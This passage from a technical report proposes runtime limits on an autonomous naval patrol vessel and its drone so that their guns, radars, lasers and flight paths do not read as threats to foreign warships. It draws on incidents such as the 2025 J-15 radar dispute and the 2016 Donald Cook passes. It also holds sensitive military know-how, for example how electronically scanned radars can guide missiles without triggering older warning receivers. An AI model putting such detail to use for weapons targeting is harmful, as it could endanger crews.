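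Sometimes no direction satisfies every cone. McQuinn and colleagues studied a spacecraft filter that enforced several limits at once, including keeping a sensor away from the sun. In 5,000 simulated runs that started within every limit and used exact measurements, 1.68% still broke at least one. The sun limit was broken most often, in about half of the failed runs. When the filter found no command that met all its limits, it passed the original command through unchanged. On the patrol vessel, this would return control of the gun to the planner in the most crowded situations, so the monitor should switch to the backup action when it finds no solution.

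The researchers also let designers mark one limit as less important, so that the system breaks that limit first when it can't meet all of them. They initially marked the radio link to the ground. When they repeated a run with the sun limit marked instead, the sensor pointed too close to the sun. The patrol vessel's designers could use this method to make the vessel give up a camera view or a convenient resting position before its gun enters any cone.

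Raising the gun usually keeps it from pointing at a ship. A barrel at 60 degrees, about the highest SIG SAUER's mount can reach, is roughly 60 degrees away from every ship on the horizon, so this is a better resting position than straight over the bow. With a cone of 18 degrees, though, the raised gun could point too close to a helicopter flying at 300 metres once the helicopter is within about 330 metres horizontally. The gun can then turn to the opposite bearing without being lowered. Only several aircraft overhead at the same time would leave it no permitted direction.

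A raised barrel also needs a brake that holds it up without electricity. Otherwise a power failure could let a heavy barrel sink to the horizontal, where it might point at the frigate.

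## Keeping radar, lasers and lights from reading as a threat

A patrol vessel can alarm a frigate by holding a radar or laser beam on it, even with the vessel's gun pointed upward. But the vessel needs radar to avoid hitting the frigate, so the restraint has to allow the signals needed for navigation and block those that another crew would take for the start of an attack.

### Search and tracking

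A radar measures the distance to an object by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes. In search mode, the antenna turns steadily and its beam sweeps past each contact once per turn. In track-while-scan, the antenna keeps turning while software links the echoes from successive turns into a track of each contact. In single-target track, the radar stops sweeping and follows one contact. *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (Mellen, 2000), a US Navy training course, describes automatic circuits that keep a weapons-control antenna pointed toward the strongest echo.

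Single-target track suits weapons because it updates the contact's position almost continuously. If a search antenna takes 2.5 seconds to rotate once, a jet flying at 250 metres per second moves more than 600 metres between sweeps, which is too far for accurate gunfire. Some missiles also home on radar energy reflected from the target, so the launching ship must keep a beam on the target until the missile hits. According to Mellen, fire-control systems usually do this with a continuous wave, a signal with no gaps.

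Warships and combat aircraft carry receivers that detect these signals. An aircraft's radar warning receiver measures the frequency, strength and direction of the incoming pulses, how long each lasts and how far apart they are. The Naval Air Warfare Center's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997) gives the interval between pulses as one divided by the pulse rate, so a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second sends one every millisecond. The receiver's software then compares these measurements with a library of known radars to find a match.

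The receiver also records how the signal's strength changes over time, which shows whether the beam is sweeping past or staying on it. A chart in the Japan Ministry of Defense's *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* (2019) depicts a rotating search radar as a row of separate spikes and a fire-control radar as one long, intense signal.

Crews have to infer why somebody is tracking them, because no receiver can measure intent. With older radars, this inference was fairly reliable. Those radars had to stop sweeping before they could guide a missile, so a change from intermittent spikes to a continuous signal was the last warning before a launch, according to The Aviationist's *Chinese J-15s 'Lock On' JASDF F-15s Near Okinawa* (2025).

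### How electronically scanned arrays blur the difference

Many newer radars replace the moving dish with an electronically scanned array, a flat panel of small radiating elements. The radar steers its beam by shifting the timing of the waves from each element, so the beam can change direction in far less than a millisecond. The radar can therefore search a wide area and return to one contact for a few milliseconds at a time, without the long unbroken signal that used to mark a lock-on.

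The Aviationist reports that such a radar can guide a missile for most of its flight without setting off an older warning receiver. *RadarML* (2026), a collection of recorded radar pulses, describes modern radars that change their frequency, power, pulse length and modulation from one pulse to the next. *Sig2text, a Vision-language model for Non-cooperative Radar Signal Parsing* (2025) notes that designers sometimes combine two kinds of modulation to make interception less likely. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) reviews research that trained neural networks to recognise a radar's mode from a stream of its pulses, but a frigate's crew cannot assume that their own receiver does this reliably.

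Arrays are also spreading to small naval radars. *Experimental Characterization of a Multifunction X-Band AESA Radar Demonstrator* (Mancuso, Meucci and colleagues, 2026) describes coastal tests of a compact array against real ships and a jammer. The same panel located targets, suppressed the jamming and made radar images of ships. Imaging would let the patrol vessel identify a frigate at night without pointing a gun camera at it. But this kind of imaging relies on the ship's own motion, so the beam normally has to keep returning to the frigate for several seconds, and its crew may take that for tracking.

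### The dispute of 6 December 2025

Japan and China disagreed publicly about this ambiguity in December 2025. The Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning was training in the Pacific southeast of Okinawa, and Japan had sent F-15 fighters to watch its aircraft. According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025), a J-15 fighter from the carrier illuminated one F-15 intermittently from about 16:32 to 16:35 on 6 December. From about 18:37 to 19:08, a J-15 did the same to another F-15. The ministry said the illumination was dangerous and went beyond what safe flight required. It reported no damage or injuries.

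China's navy replied on 7 December that Japanese aircraft had repeatedly approached a training area it had announced in advance. Its spokesperson did not say whether the radar illumination had happened, according to Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets*. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that carrier aircraft of all countries commonly switch on search radar in training, and called it "a normal measure to ensure flight safety", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *China Claims Radar Lock-On Conducted for Search Purposes* (2025).

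Japan answered China's claims without relying on proof of which radar mode the J-15s had used. In the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Remarks by Defense Minister against China's Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025), Shinjiro Koizumi argued that fighters use radar for both searching and fire control, and that a pilot who detects the beam "cannot clearly discern its intended purpose". He added that a pilot using radar for safety, for example in poor visibility, would not illuminate another aircraft intermittently in this way.

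The two sides also disputed the warning. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster released what it said was a recording of a Chinese ship notifying a Japanese one. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) acknowledged that a Japanese ship had received a short message that flight training was about to begin, but objected that the message gave no area or scale and that China had issued no formal notice to airmen or shipping. *China Releases Audio Data over Radar Incident* (Adnkronos, 2025) cites Chinese media as saying that an F-15 came within 50 kilometres and that Chinese forces detected its radar. Japan maintained that its F-15s had not used their radars against the carrier's aircraft.

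Public evidence does not show which radar mode the Chinese pilots used. Koizumi did not name it, and analysts told Naval News that he probably wanted to hide what Japanese receivers can detect. The word "intermittently" doesn't help much. In *Japan says China military jet locked radar on its aircraft* (Vaid, 2025), a defence official said there was no need to use radar intermittently just to locate aircraft. But a sweeping search radar also illuminates each aircraft intermittently, and would keep doing so for half an hour if both aircraft stayed within its field of view. The pattern could equally come from a pilot who repeatedly locked on and released the lock. A recording of the pulses might distinguish these cases, but neither government has published one.

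The pilots' intentions are even harder to establish. Takabatake (2026) infers in *China's Radar Illumination and Information Releases as a Hybrid Warfare Operation* that China planned the episode, because its publicity was quick and well organised. That is weak evidence, because a government already in a dispute with Japan over Taiwan could have had its press offices ready anyway.

### Two disputes between warships and their neighbours

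Japan had been in a similar argument with South Korea since 20 December 2018, when one of its P-1 patrol aircraft photographed the South Korean destroyer Gwanggaeto the Great. The evidence should have been clearer in this case, because the destroyer carried separate radars for searching and for fire control. Analysts at Japan's Ministry of Defense concluded from the signal's frequency, strength and waveform that the destroyer's fire-control radar, a STIR-180, had illuminated the aircraft continuously and more than once. The aircraft's crew checked the destroyer's gun and saw that it was not pointing at them.

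South Korea denied that the radar had transmitted. The Ministry of National Defense's *Official Statement of the ROK MND regarding the JMSDF Patrol Aircraft Incident* (2019) cites two re-enactments, interviews with the crew and saved data from the ship's combat system. It also accuses the P-1 of flying in a threatening way, at an altitude of 150 metres and a distance of 500 metres. The destroyer's crew had used an optical camera to identify the aircraft, and Seoul explained at the time that this camera is mounted on the tracking radar's antenna. Aiming the camera would therefore have turned the antenna towards the P-1 even with the radar not transmitting, just as aiming a camera fixed to a gun turns the gun.

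Each side asked for evidence that the other would not give. Japan proposed comparing its recordings with the STIR-180's specifications and record of use, but South Korea refused because the radar's frequencies are secret. Japan published the signal as a sound clip, but South Korea dismissed it because it lacked the date, the direction and the characteristics of the waves. In June 2024 the two governments agreed on communication procedures for their ships, aircraft and headquarters. According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara in Singapore* (2024), the agreement included compliance with CUES, and neither side had changed its account of the facts.

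On 7 March 2026, a Chinese corvette directed fire-control radar at the Philippine frigate Miguel Malvar near Sabina Shoal in the South China Sea, according to Defense News' *Chinese corvette recently trained its weapons on Philippine frigate, officials confirm* (2026). The frigate's crew challenged the corvette by radio, and the Philippine Navy says the Chinese crew then switched the radar off. The aggregator Particle News reports in *Philippines says Chinese corvette locked fire control radar on navy frigate* that China rejected the accusation. In a 2020 encounter, the Philippine corvette Conrado Yap had no equipment to verify whether a Chinese ship was targeting her.

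Even governments with recordings cannot agree on what happened, so an autonomous vessel needs a limit that leaves as little as possible to interpretation. A ban on "fire-control radar", the term in CUES, works for a ship like the South Korean destroyer, where an engineer can cut power to one antenna. On a vessel with a single array, the ban could cover the whole radar or none of it. The designer should instead limit the waveform, the dwell time (how long the beam stays on a contact) and the way the beam moves.

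### A dwell limit for the patrol vessel

The patrol vessel's navigation radar has a beam 1.5 degrees wide and turns 24 times a minute. One turn takes 2.5 seconds, so the beam moves at 144 degrees per second and passes a point on the frigate in

1.5 / 144 ≈ 0.010 seconds

That is 10 milliseconds in every 2.5 seconds, or about 0.4% of the time, whereas a tracking beam can stay on the frigate continuously.

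A reasonable limit would be 50 milliseconds in any period of 2.5 seconds. In the notation of the aiming formula, where *E* means an encounter is on and *R* means someone has released the restraint, it is

G[(E ∧ ¬R) → (D ≤ 50 ms)]

Here *D* is the longest total time that the beam has covered any single direction during the last 2.5 seconds. The table shows how the limit applies to five kinds of radar behaviour.

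| Behaviour | Time on one point in 2.5 s | Looks in 2.5 s | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full turns, 1.5° beam | 10 ms | 1 | Yes |
| Full turns, 4° beam from a smaller antenna | 28 ms | 1 | Yes |
| Sweeps of a 30° sector around the frigate, 1.5° beam | 125 ms | 12 | No |
| Array returning to the frigate for 2 ms at a time | 10 ms | 5 | Yes |
| Single-target track | 2,500 ms | Continuous | No |

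The array passes the dwell limit because it divides the same 10 milliseconds into five short looks, which give it five positions for the frigate instead of one. Even shorter looks could improve its tracking further. The dwell limit therefore needs a second rule for how the beam moves. During an encounter, the radar must point the beam equally often in every direction at a given height, on a schedule that does not use the contact list. An antenna turning at constant speed satisfies this rule without software.

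The limit has to apply to each direction rather than to the frigate as a whole. At 200 metres, a 120-metre frigate broadside to the vessel covers about 33 degrees, so the beam touches some part of her for about 240 milliseconds on every turn, but a receiver on her mast is in the beam for only 10 milliseconds. When the limit applies in every direction, the monitor can also enforce it without the frigate's position, so she is covered even if the vessel has misjudged her position or failed to detect her.

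### Does collision avoidance need more?

Collision avoidance requires tracking, but track-while-scan is usually enough. Merchant ships already track others automatically with rotating antennas. Suppose a frigate is 2 kilometres from the autonomous vessel and each look has a typical bearing error of half a degree, or about 17 metres at that range. If the vessel fits a straight line to 12 looks taken over about half a minute, the typical error in the frigate's sideways speed is about 0.6 metres per second. If the frigate holds its course, the vessel's forecast of its position 100 seconds later will typically be off by about 65 metres. That error is acceptable if the vessel plans to pass several hundred metres away, but not 100 metres away.

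Fast or turning craft are harder to follow. A speedboat approaching at 30 metres per second covers 500 metres in about 17 seconds, so the radar gets only six or seven looks at it. The designer can double the antenna's rotation speed, which gives twice as many looks, each half as long, and leaves the total dwell time unchanged. Cameras can also follow the boat between looks without emitting anything. The monitor should not relax the limit automatically when a collision seems near, because a vessel that started tracking a frigate as the two ships closed would look most threatening at the worst moment.

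At 10 metres per second, the frigate moves 25 metres between looks. The gun's keep-out cone uses the same track, so it needs a slightly wider margin in case the ship turns.

### Permitted modes and forbidden modes

A designer can control the waveform with a list of forbidden modes or a list of permitted ones. A forbidden list might contain single-target track, missile illumination and sector search, leaving the mission software free to use everything else. This suits an older radar with a few fixed modes, but the list goes out of date as soon as the manufacturer adds a precise tracking mode under a new name. For a radar that can vary every pulse, the list would also have to cover a very large number of combinations, since just ten frequencies, five pulse lengths, five pulse intervals and four kinds of modulation make 1,000.

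A permitted list blocks anything that is not on it. For the patrol vessel, the list could contain one entry: pulses between 9.3 and 9.5 gigahertz, a band that civilian ships use, in three fixed lengths, with the antenna turning at about 24 revolutions a minute. The monitor can check the signal against this entry with a small receiver beside the antenna, which measures what the radar actually transmits instead of relying on the command sent to it. If the signal does not match, the monitor cuts the transmitter's power.

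The list should favour signals that foreign receivers already recognise as navigation radar. A frigate's receiver could classify a harmless new military waveform as unknown. Some civilian radars may also be mistaken for threats. Mellen's course, written in 2000, describes continuous-wave radar as used almost exclusively for missile guidance, but manufacturers have since sold continuous-wave navigation radars for small craft. A receiver with an old signal library might confuse the two, though the civilian signal is much weaker.

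Predictable signals are easier to jam, and the vessel also gives up ship imaging. Each new mode must be approved before it joins the permitted list. These drawbacks seem acceptable on a peacetime patrol, because an officer can release the restraint if someone starts jamming the radar. But the vessel still needs a working radar when the monitor cuts off an array. The cheapest solution is to fit an ordinary navigation radar that keeps turning throughout, and to give any fire-control radar a separate power switch that stays off until the restraint is released.

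### Rangefinders, designators, dazzlers and searchlights

Lasers have caused disputes similar to those over radar. The US Pacific Fleet said that in February 2020 a Chinese destroyer west of Guam directed a laser at a US patrol aircraft. The crew could not see the beam, but a sensor aboard detected it. Three years later, the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding crew members of the patrol ship Malapascua with a green laser. China replied that its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer to measure the other ship's distance and speed and to signal directions. As with the J-15s, the other side saw a threat in what China described as an ordinary safety measure.

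A laser rangefinder measures distance by timing a light pulse's return from a target. It often sits on the gun mount because a gunner needs the distance just before firing. Many modern rangefinders use wavelengths that are much safer for the eyes, but if a frigate's laser warning receiver detects the pulse, the crew may still take it for the last step of aiming. The patrol vessel already has the distance from its radar and can leave the rangefinder off. Some autonomous boats also use lidar, which scans their surroundings with laser pulses and needs the same kind of permitted list and dwell limit as the radar.

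A laser designator aims coded pulses at a target so that a weapon can home on the reflection. It has no use in navigation. A vessel that meets foreign warships in peacetime should either not carry one or keep it behind a physical interlock.

Dazzlers are bright visible lasers that overwhelm a person's sight or a camera, usually to warn off an approaching boat. Eye-safety standards allow roughly 25 watts per square metre for an accidental glance lasting a quarter of a second. A half-watt green beam that widens by one milliradian, or one metre per kilometre, falls to that level at about 160 metres. But a lookout using 7×50 binoculars collects about 50 times as much light, which raises the safe distance to about 1,100 metres, so the safe distance should be calculated for binoculars. The beam can still spoil a helmsman's night vision far beyond that distance, so the dazzler should stay off for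 every contact unless someone authorises its use.

A searchlight is harder to ban because ships have legitimate uses for it. The collision regulations allow a ship to point one towards a danger to attract attention, as long as the light does not embarrass any vessel, and a crew may also need it to look for someone in the water. But a 4-degree beam is 35 metres across at 500 metres, so a searchlight aimed at the frigate's hull number could also reach her bridge. The patrol vessel can instead read the number with a low-light camera and keep the searchlight pointed at the sea close to its own side.

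### Predictive avoidance

Laser operators on land already keep their beams away from moving objects with a method called predictive avoidance. Observatories shine lasers into the sky to measure how the air distorts starlight, and these beams could damage sensors on satellites. In the United States, a military office called the Laser Clearinghouse prevents this in four steps:

1. The operator submits the laser's location, power, wavelength and planned directions in advance.
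2. The clearinghouse compares the beam's path with the predicted orbits of satellites.
3. It sends back the times at which the operator may fire and the times at which the laser must stay off.
4. The operator's control system closes a shutter, or the crew stops the laser, during the forbidden times.

Operators protect aircraft by detecting them in real time, because aircraft do not follow orbits. At some observatories, receivers pick up the radio replies that airliners send to air traffic control, and a shutter closes if an aircraft comes too close to the laser beam. NASA's laser-ranging stations have used a radar that points in the same direction as the laser and blocks the beam when it detects an aircraft.

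The patrol vessel could use the live version for its lasers, predicting where each contact might be during the next second and permitting a pulse only if the beam would miss all those positions. As with the gun, the margin has to cover the delay. A helicopter passing 500 metres away at 80 metres per second changes its bearing by about 9 degrees per second, so a total delay of 0.6 seconds requires a margin of at least 5.5 degrees, plus the beam width and track error. The shutter should stay closed unless every check passes, so that a dead sensor or a lost track keeps the laser off.

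This precedent is encouraging because it lets people use powerful lasers every night without leaving the decision to whoever wants to fire. But its purpose is to prevent damage, and a laser that misses a frigate by a few degrees may still worry the crew if they see it. The vessel also can't silence its navigation radar whenever it points at the frigate. That would remove the signal the crew might misread, but also the information the vessel needs to avoid a collision.

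### What the other side's receiver makes of it

All these limits apply to what the vessel transmits. The information the frigate's crew get depends on their own receiver, its library and the other signals in the area, and the designer cannot check any of these. In 2019, South Korea similarly argued that several radars had been operating nearby and that nobody should assume the published sounds came from its destroyer.

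Distance also changes how a harmless radar appears. Every antenna leaks some energy outside its main beam. If the leakage is a thousandth as strong as the beam, a receiver 1 kilometre away picks up as much power from the leakage as it would from the beam at about 32 kilometres. At close range, the frigate's receiver may therefore detect the navigation radar all the time, with a strong peak every 2.5 seconds. Good software will recognise a rotating antenna from the peaks, but an overloaded receiver may report a continuous signal.

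The navy can reduce this uncertainty by sailing the vessel past its own warships and recording what several types of receiver display. Foreign receivers may behave differently, though, so the vessel also needs a way to respond when its signals alarm someone. The Sabina Shoal encounter suggests that if a foreign ship complains by radio, or an operator ashore receives the complaint, the vessel can switch off everything except its navigation radar and announce that it has done so. Relying on radio alone is risky, however. In the 2018 dispute, South Korea said that its communications officer had heard "Korea Coast" when the Japanese crew were calling "Korea South".

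Some crews, like the one aboard the Conrado Yap, will have no suitable receiver and will judge by which way the antennas and cameras point. The patrol vessel should therefore keep any tracking antenna facing away from the frigate, even when the transmitter has no power, and should not mount its identification camera on that antenna.

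## Keeping movements from looking like an attack, and intercepting safely

An aircraft with no visible weapon and its radar off can still alarm a frigate's crew by the way it flies. INCSEA and CUES both mention simulated attacks by aircraft, but CUES does not define them, and INCSEA specifies only that they involve the simulated use of weapons. A designer therefore has to work out which features of a flight path make observers expect an attack before limiting any of them.

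### Five signs of an attack run

The most basic sign is a steady bearing. If the bearing from the ship to the aircraft stays the same while the range shrinks, the two will meet. Sailors use this test to predict collisions, and a training text for military pilots, Navy Flight Manuals' *Air Combat Maneuvering*, blames midair collisions on pilots who failed to recognise a constant bearing. If the ship is stationary, the bearing changes at a rate of

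v·sin β / d

where *v* is the aircraft's speed, *d* is its range and *β* is the angle between its direction of flight and a straight line to the ship. When the aircraft heads straight for the ship, *β* is zero and the bearing does not change at all. Unfortunately, a harmless flight looks much the same at first. Suppose an aircraft flies at 120 knots (62 metres per second) on a course that will pass 2 kilometres from the ship. In the first half-minute after it comes within 5 nautical miles, its bearing changes by only about 3 degrees.

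Observers also watch the closing speed, which determines how long they have to decide. They notice whether the aircraft's nose points at them, because fixed guns, unguided rockets and most missile seekers cover the area ahead. Descent worries them because pilots dive to aim at a ship, and one-way attack drones dive to hit one. Radio silence changes how a crew interprets these movements. The frigate's own helicopter approaches to land nose-on, descending and on a steady bearing, but it does not alarm the crew because it is slow and its pilot is talking to the ship.

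Crews can misread these signs. Before the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, sailors aboard reported that it was descending towards them, but the ship's own recordings later showed that it had been climbing. A crew may therefore believe that an autonomous aircraft is descending towards them even if it never descends near warships.

### The passes near USS Donald Cook

Russian aircraft that flew near the American destroyer Donald Cook in April 2016 showed all these signs, except perhaps descent. According to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Ship Encounters Aggressive Russian Aircraft in Baltic Sea* (2016), two Su-24 attack jets made repeated low passes on 11 April while the ship practised deck landings with an allied helicopter in international waters. One pass came while the helicopter was refuelling on deck, and the captain halted flight operations until the jets left. The next day,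 a Russian helicopter circled the ship seven times. About 40 minutes later, two Su-24s made 11 passes in what the Navy called a "simulated attack profile", and their pilots did not answer warnings in English and Russian.

In Good Morning America's *Russian Fighters Buzz US Navy Destroyer Close Range* (2016), an American official says one jet passed 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the destroyer at an altitude of less than 100 feet. A jet flying straight on a path that misses by 9 metres is pointed only half a degree away from the ship when it is a kilometre out. At 200 metres per second, a plausible speed, the crew would have had five seconds left at that point, and they could not have told from the jet's path alone whether it would hit them.

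They had more time than that to prepare. They began calling the jets by radio while these were "still many miles away", and a jet at that speed needs about a minute and a half to cover 10 nautical miles. The jets' apparent lack of weapons, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US says Russian planes buzzed Navy ship in Baltic Sea*, was reassuring, and each harmless pass made an attack on the next one seem less likely. The captain judged several of the manoeuvres unsafe, but the ship did nothing except call the jets by radio.

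Russia's defence ministry described the same events as test flights. According to VOA News' *Russia Says Followed 'All Safety Measures' in Flyover of US Ship* (2016), the ministry said that the pilots had observed the destroyer and turned away "in observance of all safety measures", and that the ship was operating close to a Russian naval base. A pass at 9 metres is hard to reconcile with the safety claim, but INCSEA specifies no distance that would settle the dispute.

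These passes would be easy for a runtime monitor to catch, because almost any limit on distance, altitude or heading would have blocked them. An approach that stops a kilometre or two from a ship is much harder to classify, and most of the drones that crews have treated as threats probably made this kind of approach.

### Drones that crews treated as threats

On 18 July 2019, a fixed-wing Iranian drone "closed within a threatening range" of the amphibious assault ship Boxer as it passed through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Pentagon (2019). Seapower's *Iranian Drone Downed by Marine Corps Electronic Attack System* says the drone came within 1,000 yards (914 metres) and that whoever controlled it ignored radio warnings. Marines brought it down with a vehicle-mounted jammer. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later said the ship had also engaged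 a second drone but could not confirm its destruction. Iran denied losing any drones, according to Air Force Times' *US Central Command now says it engaged 2 Iranian drones, not 1* (2019).

On 3 February 2026, an F-35C fighter from the carrier Abraham Lincoln shot down an Iranian drone over the Arabian Sea, about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast. Central Command told TWZ that the drone, a Shahed-139, had "unnecessarily maneuvered toward the ship" and kept coming despite unspecified measures to calm the situation (*F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone (Updated)*). Iran's Tasnim news agency said the drone was a Shahed-129 on a lawful reconnaissance flight and had sent back its pictures before losing contact. Both types can carry weapons.

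| Encounter | What the crew saw | How long they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Cook, 2016 | Crewed jets, apparently unarmed, passing as close as 9 m and silent on the radio | Probably a minute or more after first calling; about 5 s in the last kilometre | Called by radio |
| Boxer, 2019 | A drone within 914 m, silent on the radio | About 30 s if the drone flew at 60 knots; the Pentagon gave no speed | Jammed it |
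| Abraham Lincoln, 2026 | A drone flying towards the carrier with "unclear intent" | Long enough to try other measures first; Central Command gave no time or distance | Shot it down |

The Associated Press' *U.S. shoots down Iranian drone that approached aircraft carrier, military says* (2026) also reports that Central Command's statement used the words "unclear intent." The Americans fired because the drone kept approaching and they could not tell whether it was attacking; they did not say they had concluded that it was.

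The three encounters are too few and too different to prove that crews shoot sooner at uncrewed aircraft than at crewed ones. The Abraham Lincoln had arrived during a military build-up aimed at Iran, and Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked American warships with drones. But there are good reasons to expect crews to fire sooner. As TWZ points out, destroying a drone kills nobody, so it carries less risk of escalation. An observer also cannot assume that a drone carrying no bombs is harmless, because the drone itself may be the weapon. Designers should therefore set stricter limits for uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones would need.

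### Why a distance limit is not enough

The simplest limit is a minimum distance from the frigate. Suppose that a fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, faster than the patrol vessel's own, is working with the vessel. It flies at 120 knots and heads straight for the frigate from 5 nautical miles away, and it must stay at least 1,000 metres clear. Unlike a helicopter, it cannot stop, so it has to turn. Its turning radius is

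r = v² / (g·tan φ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle, the angle at which the wings tilt. At 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 670 metres.

The aircraft flies along a circle whose centre lies one radius to its side. To miss the frigate by a distance *m*, that centre must be at least *r* + *m* from her. By Pythagoras, and with an allowance for a delay *τ* before the turn starts, the monitor has to order the turn at a range of

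D = √((r + m)² − r²) + v·τ

With a delay of two seconds, *D* is about 1,650 metres. If the frigate is steaming towards the aircraft at 10 metres per second, *D* rises to about 1,800 metres. A turn with a smaller bank angle also has to start earlier.

| Bank angle | Turning radius | Range at which the turn must be ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1,070 m | 1,890 m |
| 30° | 670 m | 1,650 m |
| 45° | 390 m | 1,460 m |

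A monitor that enforces this rule keeps the aircraft as far away as the designer intended. But by the time the turn begins, the aircraft has been heading straight for the frigate on a steady bearing for two minutes and is 27 seconds from hitting her. Her captain cannot know that the monitor is about to turn the aircraft away, and may already have fired. The 1,000-metre boundary is only 86 metres outside the range at which the Boxer's crew had judged a drone threatening.

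A larger minimum distance would help, but the aircraft could still fly straight at the frigate until it reached the new boundary, so the designer has to limit how it approaches.

### Limits on heading, closing speed and descent

The most useful extra limit is on aspect, the angle between the aircraft's nose and a line to the frigate. A reasonable rule would keep the nose at least 20 degrees off that line whenever the frigate is within 5 nautical miles. If the aircraft crosses the 5-mile boundary on a heading 20 degrees to one side and flies straight on, it will pass about 3.2 kilometres from the frigate, and the angle will grow all the way. This limits the mission only slightly, because at that distance a camera with a 2-degree view covers a width of about 110 metres, or 6 centimetres per pixel in an image 1,920 pixels wide, which is enough to read a hull number in clear air.

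The monitor has to check where the nose points and where the aircraft is going separately, because wind can make the two differ. In a 30-knot crosswind, an aircraft flying at 120 knots has to point its nose about 14 degrees into the wind to hold a straight track. Its path could then point 20 degrees away from the frigate while its nose, which the ship's lookouts can see, points only 6 degrees away.

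The rule also needs a short time allowance. An aircraft that circles while it waits points in every direction once per lap, and at 30 degrees of bank its nose is within 20 degrees of a distant frigate for between seven and eight seconds each time. An allowance of ten seconds permits this and gives the aircraft time to turn away if the frigate manoeuvres across its nose. A figure of eight is better because it can keep the nose at least 60 degrees away from the frigate, provided both straight legs lie 60 degrees off the line to the frigate and every turn is away from it.

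Turning the nose aside does little to slow the approach. An aircraft flying 20 degrees off the direct line still closes at 94% of its full speed. The designer can therefore add a time limit, such as

(d − 1,000 m) / closing speed ≥ 30 seconds

which keeps the aircraft at least half a minute from the 1,000-metre boundary for as long as it is approaching. The 120-knot aircraft never breaks this limit on the track that passes 3.2 kilometres away. A jet flying the same track at 400 knots would break it about 6.4 kilometres from the frigate and would have to slow down or turn wider. This is the right result, because a faster aircraft gives her crew less time to work out what it is doing.

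The monitor could require at least 300 metres of altitude near the frigate and forbid descent while the aircraft's nose points within 60 degrees of the frigate. The patrol vessel's small aircraft still has to land, but it can make its final approach on a heading away from the frigate. The minimum altitude would not apply during that approach.

Preventing radio silence takes a rule that requires the aircraft to transmit, rather than one that limits what it does. A 2017 safety bulletin for the Baltic, reprinted in *Principles and best practices in case of air Encounters* (2017) from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, lists the minimum information that aircraft in an encounter should exchange: their identity, their intended manoeuvres, any event that could affect safety and any emergency. An uncrewed aircraft can broadcast most of this automatically before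 it comes within 5 nautical miles of the other aircraft. The transmitter should be aboard the aircraft so that it still works if the aircraft loses contact with its controllers, as Tasnim said the Iranian drone did.

A training text reposted by Navy Flight Manuals limits how crewed aircraft may fly past ships to identify them. The stated aim is to avoid confusion about intent. Pilots may not "zoom" a ship, which means approaching it threateningly and then breaking off. They must stay at least a mile away when crossing a ship's bow, except to get its attention, and at least 500 feet from its side when flying below 1,000 feet. They should avoid flying overhead, and the first pass must be offset to one side.

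These limits are much looser than those proposed for the uncrewed aircraft. They would have allowed the Japanese P-1's 500-metre pass in 2018, which South Korea called threatening. A warship's crew may need more distance than a fishing crew to feel safe, particularly when the aircraft has no visible pilot.

In narrow waters, the stricter limits may leave the aircraft no permitted path. The Strait of Hormuz is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and two or three warships, each with a 5-nautical-mile circle around it, would restrict most of the airspace over the strait. There the navy would do better to keep the aircraft on deck and watch with the vessel's mast camera.

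### Aerobatics, and the swerve that prevents a collision

Aerobatics can be a threat as well as a hazard. *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (Glaser, 2015) reports that in August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew above, below and alongside an American P-8 patrol aircraft and performed a barrel roll, apparently to show its weapons. A monitor can limit bank, pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and acceleration, which every aerobatic manoeuvre uses, so it does not need to recognise a barrel roll.

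A designer can start from American civil aviation rules, which, with some exceptions, require parachutes for anyone carried through an intentional manoeuvre of more than 60 degrees of bank or 30 degrees of pitch. Near a frigate, the limits can be much lower, for example 30 degrees of bank, 10 degrees of pitch and 1.3 times the force of gravity. A level turn at 30 degrees of bank needs only 1.15 times the force of gravity, so the aircraft could still make every turn described above. The commanded values should be somewhat lower than these limits, to allow for overshoot like that in the Guardrails flights on the X-62A.

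A strict limit on aerobatics becomes a problem when another aircraft is about to hit the autonomous one. Ignoring the time it takes to roll, a 30-degree bank moves an aircraft about 70 metres sideways in five seconds, and a 60-degree bank moves it about 210 metres. An aircraft limited to 30 degrees would therefore lose two-thirds of its escape distance.

Avoiding the collision should take priority over avoiding a misunderstanding, because only the collision is certain to cause harm. The monitor can rank the aerobatics limit below collision avoidance and relax it only while its sensors predict a collision within a few seconds. It should also turn away from the frigate where possible, return to level flight at once and send a radio message explaining the swerve.

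*Annex 2 Rules of the Air* (2024), issued by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warns that an airliner's collision-avoidance system may treat an intercepting fighter as a threat and issue an instruction to dodge it, and that the fighter's pilot may take the manoeuvre as a sign of unfriendly intentions. ICAO's solution is for the interceptor to stop transmitting its altitude within at least 37 kilometres of the airliner. The airliner's system still warns the pilots about the fighter but no longer instructs them to climb or descend.

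This remedy is less useful for an autonomous aircraft that detects other aircraft with its own cameras or radar, because it will detect the fighter anyway. Its software needs to recognise an interception. If another aircraft comes up from behind, matches its speed and settles at a steady distance to the left, the autonomous aircraft should hold its course and altitude, and swerve only if the gap becomes dangerously small.

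### Intercepting step by step

States intercept aircraft to identify or escort them. ICAO's guidance on intercepting civil aircraft divides visual identification into three phases. In Phase I, the interceptor approaches from behind and takes up a position on the left, slightly above and ahead, where the other pilot can see it, at first staying at least 300 metres away. In Phase II, it closes in gently at the same level, but no nearer than it must to get the information it needs. In Phase III, it breaks away gently in a shallow dive.

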